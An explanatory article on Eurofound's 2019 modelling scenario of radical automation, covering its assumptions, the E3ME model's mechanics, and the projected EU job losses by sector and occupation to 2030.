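# Eurofound's 2019 scenario of radical automation and its effects on employment

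## The automation debate and the programme behind the scenario, 2013–2019

Eurofound's scenario of radical automation is a model-based projection of how a rapid spread of robots and software could affect jobs in Europe by 2030. Richard Lewney and Eva Alexandri of the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics wrote it with Donald Storrie of Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, which published it as *Technology scenario* in April 2019. They assumed that machines would directly replace 12.6% or 17.2% of EU jobs, depending on the cost of automation, and found that the rest of the economy would offset only a small part of the loss, leaving employment 10% or 16% lower than it would otherwise have been.

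Eurofound (the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions) was founded in 1975 and is based near Dublin. Its board is tripartite, with members from governments, employers' organisations and trade unions. It provides research to social and employment policymakers but does not make rules itself.

The *baseline* is a projection of the economy to 2030 in which automation does not speed up. It uses population and economic forecasts from 2017, and in it EU employment grows from 231 million jobs in 2018 to 243 million in 2030. All the scenario's results are differences from this baseline, so "10% fewer jobs" means 10% fewer than the 243 million projected for 2030, which is a drop of less than 10% from the 2018 level. "EU" here means the EU28, including the United Kingdom.

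*Technical potential* is the share of jobs that available technology could automate, whatever the cost. *Direct job loss* is the number of jobs that machines or software actually replace, which was an assumption entered into the model. *Total job loss* is the model's result after adding the effects of investment, supply chains, prices and incomes. Suppose a factory replaces ten packers with a machine, the firm that builds the machine hires two people, and a café near the factory loses customers and lets one waiter go. The direct loss is ten jobs and the total loss is nine.

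### Counting the jobs that machines could do

Most of the public argument in these years was about technical potential. It began in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. *Future Employment and Automation* (Suta, Barbieri and May-Gillings, 2018) explains that Frey and Osborne started from what machines could not yet do. They named three bottlenecks: social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for people; cognitive intelligence, such as creativity and complex reasoning; and physical work in places without a fixed layout. If an occupation needed little of any of these, they classed it, and everyone who worked in it, as high-risk.

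Critics objected to that last step. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued in 2016 that people with the same job title often do quite different work, so a count should look at the tasks in each job. Using this approach, they estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 OECD countries were automatable. Suta and colleagues give 9% for the United States as well, so the drop from 47% is not due to comparing different countries.

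Assessing jobs individually instead of by occupation can greatly reduce the number counted as high-risk. In an invented example, 100 bookkeepers have an average automation risk of about 75%, and any job above 70% counts as high-risk. A count by occupation puts all 100 in the high-risk group. An individual assessment might find that 30 of them enter invoices all day and have a risk of 95%, while the other 70 also deal with clients and have a risk of 66%. The average is almost unchanged, but the high-risk count falls from 100 to 30.

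The choice of cut-off matters about as much. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini extended the task approach to 32 OECD countries in 2018 and found that 14% of jobs were "highly automatable", meaning that their probability of automation was above 70%. The share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. A further 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%, and the researchers expected large changes in the work and skills these jobs involved. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 70%, the same estimates would put the share of highly automatable jobs at 46%.

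The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, also arrived at 46% in 2017, but its figure was a share of work activities. It broke occupations down into activities and estimated how much of the time people spend on them existing technology could take over. For France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom together, the share was 46%, equivalent to 54 million full-time jobs. This does not mean that 54 million people would be out of work, because much of the potential lay in parts of jobs. McKinsey estimated that technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, but could take over about 30% of the tasks in six out of ten. How employers would respond when a job loses a third of its tasks is a separate question.

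In 2016 the bank Citi, using World Bank data built on Frey and Osborne's work, reported that 57% of jobs in the OECD were susceptible to automation. The published figures thus ran from 9% to 57%. Disagreement about how capable machines were probably explains the smaller part of this spread. According to Suta and colleagues, Nedelkoska and Quintini, like Arntz and her co-authors, started from Frey and Osborne's classification of occupations. The low estimates are therefore not independent evidence that machines could do less. They rest on the same judgements about technology but differ in what they count, so any error in those judgements would affect all of them.

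The judgements behind the scenario also reflected what was known at the time. In 2018 Suta and colleagues listed, from the literature, what machines could and could not do. They classed routine tasks, data processing and physical work in predictable surroundings as automatable, and planning, creative work and problem-solving as not. A task counted as suitable for machine learning only if it needed no long chain of reasoning. Parts of the list have dated badly. In the same chapter, they used it to estimate how many of the posts that workers vacate after 2025 would go to people and how many to machines. Lewney and colleagues cite the results as a range of 14–18%, close to the direct losses they had assumed.

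Few of these studies gave dates; they covered what technology could do and left open when, or whether, anyone would use it. Some researchers did try to set a timeline. The World Economic Forum expected 15 large economies to lose 7.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 and gain 2 million, a net loss of 5.1 million. In 2016, Marc Ingo Wolter and colleagues at Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) modelled a thoroughly digitised German economy and reached a very different result. They built the scenario in five steps, each adding another effect to the last. Compared with a baseline without the push towards digitisation, 1.5 million jobs would disappear by 2025 and 1.5 million new ones would appear, with employment shifting towards services.

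The IAB result does not contradict the high estimates of technical potential, because it concerns employment after firms have invested and people have changed what they buy. A net effect of zero can also involve considerable upheaval, since the person who loses a job in a plant is often not the person who gets the new one in an office.

### What the counts left out

Eurofound wanted to ask this later question for Europe as a whole. Lewney and colleagues described the existing analysis as "purely technical" and set out to add economics to it.

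The first omission was cost, since a job that a machine can do may not be worth automating. In another invented example, which ignores upkeep and interest, a robot that costs €105,000 pays for itself in three years if it replaces a packer on €35,000 a year. If the packer earns €7,000, it takes fifteen years, which is too long for most managers. Firms also do not automate tasks one at a time, because a machine has to fit how the rest of the work is organised. The economy as a whole can also pay for only so many machines. Storrie (2019) wrote in *The future of manufacturing in Europe*, the final report of the scenario's programme, that automating every susceptible job would take a share of GDP that was "simply unrealistic".

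The second omission was the effect on spending. Workers who lose their wages buy less, so other people lose their jobs too. But the firms that make the machines need staff. If the automated product becomes cheaper, its maker may sell more of it, and households have money left over for other things, including new products. Higher pay for the remaining workers has a similar effect. Storrie pointed out, however, that if the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, there is no boost from lower prices or higher wages.

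He used this chain of effects to reconcile the long-run growth of employment alongside technology with the view, held by three-quarters of Europeans in 2017, that robots and artificial intelligence would destroy more jobs than they created. In his account, both could be right if the losses come first and the gains take years to appear. A projection that stops in 2030 might then include the losses but miss many of the gains.

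Storrie had other reasons to doubt the more dramatic forecasts. In the 2000s, economists had warned that a very large number of European jobs could move abroad, but Eurofound found that offshoring accounted for 7% of announced job losses in 2003–2007 and less than 3% in 2015–2016. Also, if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been rising fast. In American manufacturing, it rose by 5.3% a year in the 2000s but did not grow between 2010 and 2017, while the number of manufacturing jobs rose by 7.6%.

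The precedent is a good reason not to treat "could" as "will", but it doesn't show how a different technology will turn out. The productivity figures are stronger evidence, but they show only that mass automation had not happened by 2017. Storrie himself acknowledged that the gains might still come once the technologies had spread beyond a small number of highly productive firms.

### The Future of Manufacturing programme and its three scenarios

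The scenario was part of a larger EU pilot project, the Future of Manufacturing in Europe. The European Parliament proposed the project, and DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry and the internal market, delegated it to Eurofound. According to Eurofound, the project began in 2015 and aimed to explore whether European manufacturing could stay competitive and what that would mean for the number, kind and location of jobs. It ran for about four years. At the time, policymakers were preoccupied with competition from China and with "Industry 4.0", a German term for the merging of factory production with digital technology.

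Eurofound's *The future of manufacturing in Europe* (2019) counts ten project reports, 47 case studies and descriptions of 27 policy instruments. Researchers interviewed experts on five technologies, including advanced robots and 3D printing, and visited companies to see how jobs such as car assembly and meat processing were changing. Others studied apprenticeships, regional industrial policy, small firms that export from the start, and the return of production from abroad. Most of the project's work was not modelling, but the remaining three reports were scenarios, all managed by Storrie. Each traced the effects of one large disturbance on employment to 2030.

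Eurofound's *Energy scenario* (2019), published in February, modelled full implementation of the Paris Agreement on climate change. EU employment in 2030 was 0.5% higher than in the baseline and GDP 1.1% higher, largely because of the investment needed for a low-carbon economy, but also because of lower spending on imported fossil fuels. *Trade scenario* (Lewney, Alexandri and colleagues, 2019) followed in March. It added 25 percentage points to tariffs on manufactured and agricultural goods traded between the United States and both China and the EU from 2019 onwards. It also assumed that the North American free trade agreement would collapse. A new deal had overtaken that assumption by the time of publication, but this made little difference to the European results. EU employment in 2030 was 0.3% lower than in the baseline and GDP 1.0% lower.

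The automation scenario appeared on 10 April, the same day as the programme's final report. Like its two companion scenarios, it used E3ME, Cambridge Econometrics' model of the world economy, and assumed that workers could move between jobs without friction. Its 10% job loss is more than thirty times the 0.3% loss in the trade war scenario, but comparing the two figures is misleading because the model was used differently. It calculated the trade scenario's job losses from tariffs, whereas in the automation scenario the job losses were themselves an input, and the model calculated how far other effects would soften or deepen them. Most of the 10% was therefore assumed from the start. Lewney and colleagues were open about this difference and accepted that the automation scenario could seem "highly speculative" next to the other two.

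Although the programme was about manufacturing, it modelled the whole economy, including shops and hospitals, because the technologies were not confined to factories. Lewney and colleagues expected most of the productivity gains to come in making physical goods, but a model of manufacturing alone would have left out a large part of the jobs at risk. One set of estimates they collected, published by the accountancy firm PwC in 2017, was that 64% of jobs in transport and storage in Germany and 42% in wholesale and retail trade could be automated, compared with 8.5% in education.

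It would also have cut off the spending effects that the exercise was meant to capture. Factories buy from business services and haulage firms, and factory workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. The trade scenario shows this connection because its tariffs applied only to goods. Manufacturing employment fell by 1.1%, but retailing and business services also lost 0.3–0.4% of their jobs. Lewney and colleagues attributed the service losses to weaker economic activity, and above all to households having less to spend because prices had risen and some of their members had lost jobs.

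## How the scenario was built

Lewney and colleagues first estimated how many jobs machines could do, then reduced that number to what they thought each economy could afford to automate. They entered the result into the E3ME model as the direct job loss.

### Which jobs, and at what price

For manufacturing in the EU they used a simple rule. Eurofound and Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, had forecast how many people would work in each occupation in 2030. Every manufacturing job outside managerial, professional and technical occupations counted as at risk. The shares for three branches show how widely the results vary:

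| Jobs at risk, 2030 | Food, drink and tobacco | Motor vehicles | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 58.6% | 30.1% | 20.1% |
| Germany | 84.1% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Italy | 72.3% | 57.3% | 36.1% |
| Poland | 67.7% | 84.2% | 43.8% |
| Spain | 73.5% | 70.9% | 30.9% |
| UK | 69.8% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

The rule is crude because it treats whole occupations as automatable, a step Arntz and her co-authors had objected to in Frey and Osborne's work, and treats every manager and technician as safe. Some of the gap between French and Polish car plants is probably real, because carmakers tend to keep design and head-office jobs in their home countries, but part of it may only reflect how each country classifies its workers.

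For the rest of the EU economy, and for all sectors elsewhere, Lewney and colleagues took rates from other studies. Many came from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), which covers the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Japan. PwC reanalysed the survey of workers' tasks that Arntz and her co-authors had used. It put 30% of British jobs at high risk, compared with their 10%, and argued that their method had pushed too many jobs towards the middle of the risk scale. PwC also warned that its figures showed what technology might be able to do by the early 2030s, and that not all of this automation would happen.

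For China and India, Lewney and colleagues drew on McKinsey, which put the automatable share of manufacturing at 64% and 67%. For Italy they used figures from the consultancy Ambrosetti. These sources are not very consistent. The rate for transport and storage is 64% in Germany, from PwC, and 17% in Italy, from Ambrosetti, probably more because the two firms used different methods than because the countries' transport sectors differ. For some smaller sectors, such as real estate, the list repeats PwC's British figure for all four PwC countries.

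Next came the price. In the high-cost case, automating one job in 2018 costs €103,060, in the 2005 prices that E3ME uses. In the low-cost case it costs 40% less, about €61,800. The price then falls by 5% a year as the technology improves, so after twelve years it is:

- high-cost case: €103,060 × 0.95¹² ≈ €55,700
- low-cost case: €61,836 × 0.95¹² ≈ €33,400

Lewney and colleagues picked the starting figure from a wide range of industry estimates. It is a reasonable price for an industrial robot, since the seller Robots.com currently puts a complete system at $100,000–150,000 in *How Much Do Industrial Robots Cost?*. But Lewney and colleagues give the same figure for all kinds of job, and it is harder to defend as the price of replacing a bookkeeper with software.

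In the scenario, a machine lasts 20 years and the firm recovers its cost over that time. Ignoring interest and upkeep, the price of €103,060 per job comes to about €5,150 a year, far less than a full-time wage in most of the EU. At that price, firms would want to replace nearly every worker they could, so the scenario needed some other limit on automation.

### The limit on investment

Lewney and colleagues calculated that the total cost of automating everything technically possible in China by 2030 would be more than double the country's gross fixed capital formation, which is all its spending on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets. In India it would be even more. They therefore scaled down all the automation rates until the investment looked feasible.

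They set a higher ceiling for China and India, where investment had been over 40% and over 30% of GDP in 2005–2017, than for the EU and the United States, where it had been about 20%. They call the choice of ceiling "necessarily arbitrary" and the approach "rather ad hoc", and they give no formula, so another team could not reproduce the figures. The results were as follows, with the high-cost case first in each cell and the low-cost case second:

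| | Direct job loss, % of 2030 baseline | Direct job loss, millions | Investment 2018–2030, € trillion (2005 prices) | Investment in 2030, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU28 | 12.6 / 17.2 | 30.8 / 42.0 | 3.8 / 3.1 | 7.3 / 6.0 |
| United States | 11.8 / 16.6 | 21.3 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| Japan | 5.9 / 8.2 | 4.8 / 6.7 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 3.6 / 3.0 |
| China | 6.4 / 8.9 | 49.0 / 68.6 | 6.2 / 5.3 | 15.5 / 13.1 |
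| India | 2.6 / 3.6 | 20.2 / 28.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 18.3 / 15.4 |

The high-cost case automates fewer jobs but needs more investment because each machine costs more. Japan's rate is low because PwC judged its jobs harder to automate. Japanese shop workers, for example, spend more of their time planning and organising.

The low rates in China and India have a different cause. Dividing the investment by the number of jobs gives roughly €120,000 per job in the high-cost case in Europe, the United States, China and India. A machine therefore seems to cost as much in India as in Germany, but the average Indian worker produces far less, so India reaches the investment limit much sooner. Even after the scaling, Lewney and colleagues conceded that investment as a share of GDP might be too high to be feasible in China and India.

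Automating 30.8 million jobs at €103,060 each would cost €3.2 trillion even if the price never fell, but the EU total is €3.8 trillion, or about €120,000 per job. Lewney and colleagues do not explain the difference. Replacing worn-out machines may account for part of it.

Direct losses in the low-cost case are close to 1.4 times those in the high-cost case in every region. The scenario therefore seems to apply a single multiplier rather than estimate how firms in each country would respond to cheaper machines. In the high-cost case, EU investment averages 2.1% of GDP over the whole period but reaches 7.3% in 2030, so more than a quarter of it falls in the final year.

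The headline percentages therefore depend more on the ceiling than on the task studies. If the original estimates of technical potential had all been twice as high, a larger cut would have brought them back to about the same total. The task studies mainly determine which sectors and countries lose more than others.

Such judgemental cuts were not unusual. PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018) scaled down its own estimates "by a factor of two thirds" to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers. Lewney and colleagues also pointed out that their range was consistent with Nedelkoska and Quintini's 14%. That is weak support, because the 14% measures technical potential, while 12.6% and 17.2% are meant to be what remains after taking cost into account. The cut was mild in EU manufacturing, where the low-cost case directly removes 40% of jobs, not far below the 46% and 48% that PwC considered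 technically possible in Britain and Germany.

### Supply chains and shorter hours

Digitisation also changes what firms buy from each other. All three cases include the same assumptions about this:

- By 2030, manufacturers buy twice as many information and communications technology (ICT) services as in 2016, and service firms buy 80% more.
- Purchases of transport and logistics fall by 1% in industry and 0.6% in services.
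- Purchases of raw materials and other inputs fall by 1%.
- Purchases of education rise by 2%, to cover extra training.
- Firms in the EU spend an additional €102.8 billion over 12 years on updating equipment and data storage.
- Annual investment in new systems is 0.5% higher in farming and manufacturing and 0.2% higher in services.

The ICT figures and the extra 0.5% of investment come from *Economy 4.0 and its labour market and economic impacts* (Wolter, Mönnig and colleagues, 2016), the German study of digitisation that found job losses and gains of 1.5 million each. Wolter and colleagues asked what it would cost to raise the "level of digitisation" of German companies to 80% by 2025, from 37% in manufacturing and 44% in services. They based the savings partly on company surveys, then adjusted them so that firms would earn a return of almost 8%.

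Lewney and colleagues applied the ICT figures to the whole EU and gave firms five more years. The transfer is awkward because the German scenario was much milder. Wolter and colleagues assumed that digitisation would raise labour productivity by little more than 1%, whereas at least an eighth of all jobs disappear in the Eurofound cases.

The shorter-hours case has the same machines and investment as the low-cost case, but governments everywhere cut working time by 5%. A 40-hour week becomes 38 hours and a 20-hour week becomes 19. Pay per job stays the same, so hourly pay rises by about 5.3%. The 17.2% now measures the loss of work rather than jobs. For every 100 baseline jobs, 82.8 jobs' worth of work remains, which takes about 87 people working the shorter hours. On this arithmetic alone, the cut in hours reduces the direct loss of jobs from 17.2% to 12.8%.

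This raises employers' wage bills, which reduces their savings from automation. Lewney and colleagues did not assume that people work harder when their hours are shorter.

### One automated job in the model

Suppose that in 2018 a machine at the high-cost price replaces a packer who earns €35,000 a year. This example applies the model's steps to an invented wage.

The packer's household loses €35,000 a year, less any benefits, and spends less in shops and restaurants. The employer saves the wage and sets aside about €5,150 a year for the machine, so its costs fall by nearly €30,000. It passes on part of the saving in lower prices, which lets other households buy more with the same money and helps the employer sell more abroad. The rest goes to profits or to higher pay for the remaining staff.

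The employer has also placed an order worth €103,060. To fill it, machine builders, electronics firms and software companies hire staff and buy parts from their own suppliers. Some of those firms are in other countries, so part of the money goes to imports. Lewney and colleagues expected few new jobs from such orders, because machine builders are automating too.

The packer's household loses a wage every year, but the employer buys the machine only once, so the jobs in machine building last only as long as other firms keep ordering.

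### How E3ME sets employment and wages

E3ME does this calculation for about 60 countries and regions and, in Europe, for nearly 70 sectors. It is *demand-led*: firms produce what customers order and hire the people they need to produce it. Cambridge Econometrics' *E3ME Technical Manual v6.1* (2019) gives a long-run equation for employment in each sector, which, without a term for oil prices, is:

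ln(employment) = a + b₁ ln(output) + b₂ ln(real wage cost) + b₃ ln(hours) + b₄ ln(knowledge) + b₅ ln(capital)

Here "knowledge" is accumulated research spending and "capital" is accumulated investment. Because the equation uses logarithms, b₁ is roughly the percentage change in jobs that goes with a 1% change in output. Cambridge Econometrics requires b₁ to be zero or positive and b₂ and b₃ to be zero or negative, so higher output never reduces employment, and higher wages or longer hours never raise it. A second equation models yearly changes in employment and closes part of the gap between actual and long-run employment each year.

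Once the direct losses are in the model, the equation determines how the remaining jobs respond to changes in output, wages and hours. Cambridge Econometrics estimated these responses from data for 1970–2012. No European economy automated an eighth of its jobs in twelve years during that period, so applying the estimates to this scenario is a large extrapolation.

The wage equation is based on a theory of bargaining in which a trade union wants both higher pay and more jobs, but knows that employers will hire fewer people if pay rises. In the equation, pay in a sector rises with output per worker, pay elsewhere and unemployment benefits, and falls when unemployment rises. Automation therefore pushes wages up by increasing output per remaining worker, and down by increasing the number of people looking for work.

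This is the main difference between E3ME and *computable general equilibrium* models, the standard alternative. In their usual version, prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand in every market. If machines displace 15 workers out of 100, wages fall until employers want to hire everyone willing to work at the new rate, so the damage is mainly lower pay. In E3ME, wages also respond to unemployment, but employers without additional orders have little reason to hire, so the 15 can remain jobless for years.

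The choice of model can therefore determine the result. Dwesar, Kőműves and colleagues (2022), in *E3ME Model Manual v9.0*, acknowledge that the two types of model can give opposite results for GDP from the same climate policies. They attribute this to unrealistic assumptions in equilibrium models, though they developed E3ME and so are hardly neutral. Over twelve years, lasting unemployment after a shock of this size seems more realistic than full re-employment, but the case for it is weaker over several decades.

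The demand-led approach makes the results gloomier in some respects, but it also allows for job gains that an equilibrium model might not show. In many equilibrium models, an investment boom has to draw money away from other spending. Cambridge Econometrics does not assume this "crowding out" in full, so spending on machines can add to total demand and create jobs.

E3ME also takes public spending, tax rates and interest rates as given. Unless the modellers change them, governments do not spend more and central banks do not cut rates in response to millions of people losing their jobs.

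E3ME produces results by sector, and the Warwick Labour Market Extension converts them into figures by occupation. According to Meagher, Pang and Wilson, E3ME treats the countries as one connected system, while the extension handles each country separately.

### Effects left out

Lewney and colleagues noted that past waves of automation had eventually created work in new products, but they included none in their model. Wolter and colleagues did, assuming that by 2025 German households would buy 2% more goods and 3% more services because of them. With similar assumptions about exports and public spending, this added 220,000 jobs by 2035, about 0.5% of German employment. That was enough to matter in their mild scenario, but new products would have to create far more work to offset a direct loss of 12.6%.

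The scenario also has no explicit *skills-complementarity effect*, the extra demand for people who can use and supervise the new machines. Lewney and colleagues thought too little was known to estimate its size. Including it would probably have reduced the job losses.

Obstacles to changing job or region would have had the opposite effect. In E3ME, a software company that needs programmers can find them, even if the people looking for work are packers in another part of the country. Cambridge Econometrics recommends checking separately whether large changes in employment are feasible. Lewney and colleagues did not model these obstacles, but warned that in past restructuring such obstacles had led to long-term unemployment and to people leaving the labour force.

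Finally, E3ME has only one representative household per region, so it omits the effect of income distribution on spending. Richer households save more of any extra income, so moving money from wages to profits should reduce spending. Lewney and colleagues accepted that consumer spending could fall by more than they estimated.

The report does not discuss a possible error in the opposite direction. For lack of data, Cambridge Econometrics either estimates households' income from dividends and similar sources, holds it fixed, or ties it to wages. In the last two cases, the additional profits from automation never reach households in the model, so consumer spending falls by more than it should.

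## What the scenario projected for countries, sectors and occupations

In 2030 the EU has 219 million jobs in the high-cost case, 204 million in the low-cost case and 217 million in the shorter-hours case, compared with 243 million in the baseline. These figures are 5%, 12% and 6% below the 2018 level. Lewney and colleagues give these results for the EU28:

| 2030, % difference from baseline | High-cost case | Low-cost case | Shorter-hours case |
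|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −10.0 | −16.0 | −10.9 |
| Direct loss (assumed) | −12.6 | −17.2 | −17.2 |
| GDP | +6.6 | +4.4 | +5.9 |
| Investment | +39.9 | +34.7 | +33.5 |
| Consumer spending | −5.3 | −6.7 | −4.6 |
| Consumer prices | −1.9 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Exports outside the EU | +5.9 | +5.6 | +6.3 |
| Imports from outside the EU | +5.0 | +4.5 | +4.6 |
| Net domestic product | +2.9 | +1.4 | +3.7 |

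### More output from fewer workers

GDP measures what an economy produces, regardless of how many people produce it. In the high-cost case, employment is 10% lower and GDP 6.6% higher than they would otherwise have been, so output per job is about 18% higher. In the low-cost case, output per job is about 24% higher.

In a demand-led model, somebody has to buy the extra output, and the buyers are mainly other firms. Investment is about a fifth of GDP, so a rise of 39.9% adds about 8% to GDP. Consumer spending is a little over half of GDP, so a fall of 5.3% subtracts about 3%. Trade makes little difference. These rough sums give a gain of about 5%, somewhat less than the model's 6.6%, but in both cases the economy makes more machines and software and fewer of the things that households buy.

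Households lose more in wages than they gain from lower prices. Their spending still falls by less than employment, partly because they have other income besides wages. In *Trade scenario*, Lewney and colleagues explain that taxes and benefits also limit the loss in E3ME, because people who lose their jobs pay less tax and unemployment benefits replace part of their pay. Benefits rise only with formal unemployment, however, so they do not rise for the people who stop looking for work.

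GDP rises less in the low-cost case than when machines are more expensive. Firms buy more machines but spend less on them in total, so machine builders have less work. The machines also replace more people, which cuts consumer spending further, and the larger fall in prices does not make up for this. Part of the GDP gain is therefore the cost of automating. A technology that needed even more resources to do the same job would raise GDP by more, at least while firms were installing it.

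Net domestic product partly corrects this problem by leaving out what firms spend to replace worn-out equipment. In the scenario, machines lose 5% of their value each year, so a firm with €1 million worth of robots must spend about €50,000 a year to maintain that value. After this deduction, the gain shrinks to 2.9% in the high-cost case and 1.4% in the low-cost case. The shorter-hours case has the largest net gain, at 3.7%, although the high-cost case has the highest GDP.

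Ending the projection in 2030 also makes the results look better, because automation investment in the high-cost case is then at its highest, at 7.3% of GDP. If this investment fell back to its average of 2.1%, the economy would lose demand worth about 5% of GDP, most of the 6.6% gain, before allowing for imports. The displaced workers would still be without their wages. Lower prices and new products might have created more jobs by then, but a projection to 2030 can't show which effect would be larger.

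### How many of the lost jobs came back

In the high-cost case, the rest of the economy offsets about a fifth of the loss, or roughly 6 million jobs, reducing it from 12.6% to 10.0%. In the low-cost case, it offsets only 7%, or about 3 million jobs, reducing the loss from 17.2% to 16.0%.

Lewney and colleagues warn that all their projections are very uncertain, but call the small size of this offset "reasonably credible". The offset is small in both cases, but it almost triples as a share of the loss when machines cost more, because the orders for them are worth more and fewer people lose their wages. It therefore depends heavily on the machine price, which they chose from a wide range, and on the omission of new products. The model supports the claim that machine building alone would not replace most of the lost jobs by 2030, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

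In the high-cost case, the scenario projects a direct loss of 11.8% of American employment, but about a quarter of this is offset, leaving employment 9% below the baseline. In the low-cost case, the direct loss is 16.6% and about a sixth is offset, leaving employment 14% below the baseline. Lewney and colleagues do not explain why the low-cost offset is roughly twice as large as Europe's, although American firms spend a smaller share of GDP on automation.

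China and India have the largest GDP gains but much smaller percentage job losses, because their output per worker is low and even investment that is enormous relative to GDP replaces only a small share of the workforce. India's direct loss is 3.6% in the low-cost case, and the investment boom offsets most of it, leaving a small net loss. With shorter hours, India ends up with slightly more jobs than in the baseline. This depends on investment on a scale that Lewney and colleagues doubted was feasible. Their executive summary describes the potential job loss in China and India as "high", which contradicts the results and is probably a mistake.

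### What shorter hours do

Cutting hours by 5% without cutting pay per job reduces the EU job loss from 16.0% to 10.9%, leaving almost 13 million more people in work. Lewney and colleagues attribute this to redistribution, because the wage share falls by less, households spend more and firms need more staff. Storrie reached the same conclusion in the programme's final report, writing that the economy recovers an appreciable part of the loss only with "some redistribution from capital to labour".

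Most of the improvement probably has a simpler cause. As Cambridge Econometrics explains in its manual, E3ME counts employment by the number of people in work. If more people share the same work, the number of jobs goes up. A rough calculation, which Lewney and colleagues do not make, separates this effect from the extra spending:

- In the low-cost case, 84.0 jobs remain out of every 100 in the baseline.
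- With hours 5% shorter, the same work takes 84.0 ÷ 0.95 = 88.4 people, a loss of 11.6%.
- The model's result is a loss of 10.9%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for extra spending and everything else.

Work-sharing therefore accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.1 points. Total hours worked fall by 16.0% in the low-cost case and by 15.4% in the shorter-hours case, so the total amount of work is only slightly higher with shorter hours.

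The 0.7-point figure is consistent with the programme's other two scenarios, *Trade scenario* and Eurofound's *Energy scenario*, in which EU employment generally changed by about half as much as GDP. GDP is 1.5 points higher in the shorter-hours case than in the low-cost case, so the same ratio would give about 0.7 points.

The calculation assumes that every hour one worker gives up goes to another. In E3ME, higher hourly pay discourages hiring, so some of those hours may disappear. If so, the extra spending must have created more jobs than the estimated 0.7 points. Its effect would have to be several times larger to be the main cause.

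The direct loss of 17.2% of work is equivalent to a loss of 12.8% of jobs. The final loss is 10.9% of jobs, so the economy recovers about 15% of the direct loss. Lewney and colleagues also compare the 10.9% with the unconverted 17.2%, which makes the recovery seem to be more than a third. The 15% is twice the share recovered in the low-cost case, which suggests that redistribution helps, but it is a small part of the loss.

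Employers bear the direct cost but pass some of it on to customers, so consumer prices fall by 2.1% instead of 4.8%. Exports still rise slightly more than in the low-cost case, probably because every country in the scenario shortens hours at the same time, so European firms do not fall behind their competitors and foreign households also have more to spend. A country that shortened hours alone could not count on either effect.

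### Sectors

Manufacturing and utilities lose the largest shares of their jobs, about 20% in the high-cost case and 30–35% in the low-cost case. Transport and communications is the other badly affected sector. This ranking largely follows from the technical estimates that Lewney and colleagues started with. PwC's estimate for water, sewage and waste management, for example, was 63%.

The differences between direct and total job losses are more interesting because they come from the model. In the low-cost case, manufacturing loses 40% of its jobs directly, but its total loss is smaller because it builds many of the machines that other sectors buy. Most other sectors also recover a few jobs through orders for equipment and software, or for the parts and services that go into them.

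Distribution, retail, hotels and catering is the exception, with a total loss larger than its direct loss in both the high-cost and the low-cost case. Shops and restaurants receive few of the orders for machines, and they depend most directly on household spending. Some of their workers therefore lose their jobs because customers who have lost their own jobs to machines spend less.

In the shorter-hours case, the sector's total loss is smaller than its direct loss. Lewney and colleagues again attribute this to redistribution. Higher household spending should help shops more than most businesses, but part of the difference comes from comparing lost jobs with lost work.

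### Occupations

The Warwick Labour Market Extension divides the results among 41 occupational groups. The percentages below come from its job numbers for a selection of them:

| EU28 | Jobs in 2018, millions | Baseline in 2030, millions | High-cost case, % difference from baseline | Low-cost case, % difference from baseline | Shorter-hours case, % difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
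| Plant and machine operators | 5.0 | 5.0 | −19.3 | −30.7 | −26.8 |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 9.4 | 9.4 | −14.4 | −21.7 | −17.2 |
| Science and engineering technicians | 7.9 | 8.3 | −13.1 | −21.9 | −17.4 |
| Numerical and material recording clerks | 7.7 | 6.9 | −12.9 | −20.3 | −14.9 |
| Production and specialised services managers | 4.8 | 5.3 | −10.8 | −18.0 | −13.0 |
| Sales workers | 16.0 | 16.6 | −9.2 | −14.2 | −8.5 |
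| General and keyboard clerks | 6.8 | 6.1 | −8.6 | −14.5 | −9.1 |
| Teachers | 10.0 | 9.8 | −4.1 | −6.3 | −1.2 |
| ICT professionals | 3.6 | 4.0 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −2.2 |
| All occupations | 231.1 | 243.2 | −9.9 | −16.0 | −10.7 |

The totals for the high-cost and shorter-hours cases differ slightly from E3ME's 10.0% and 10.9%, for reasons that Lewney and colleagues do not give.

Some of these jobs disappear even without extra automation. General and keyboard clerks lose about 700,000 jobs between 2018 and 2030 in the baseline, and 1.2 million in the high-cost case. Sales workers gain almost 600,000 jobs in the baseline but lose over 900,000 with automation. In the low-cost case, only five of the 41 groups have more jobs in 2030 than in 2018. By far the largest increase, 1.1 million, is among legal, social and cultural associate professionals, a group that includes legal assistants, fitness instructors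 and chefs. Their increase in the baseline is twice as large.

The ranking is strange in places. General and keyboard clerks do routine office work, a familiar candidate for automation by software, yet they lose a smaller share of their jobs than production managers or technicians. This is despite Lewney and colleagues having classed managers and technicians in manufacturing as safe.

This is because they held the share of each occupation within each sector fixed, as they had no reliable information about how it would change. Suppose an invented factory has 70 machine operators, 20 technicians and 10 managers, and machines replace 30 operators. It should be left with 40 operators, 20 technicians and 10 managers. With fixed shares, every group shrinks by 30%, leaving 49 operators, 14 technicians and 7 managers. The total is correct, but the method wrongly assigns nine of the operators' job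 losses to technicians and managers.

The occupational results therefore mostly reflect the sector results. Plant operators do badly because they work in factories, while working in schools protects teachers. Office clerks work in almost every sector, including those with small losses, so their result is near the average. Lewney and colleagues acknowledge that holding the shares fixed matters particularly in an automation scenario. This assumption probably understates the losses for operators and clerks and overstates them for managers and technicians.

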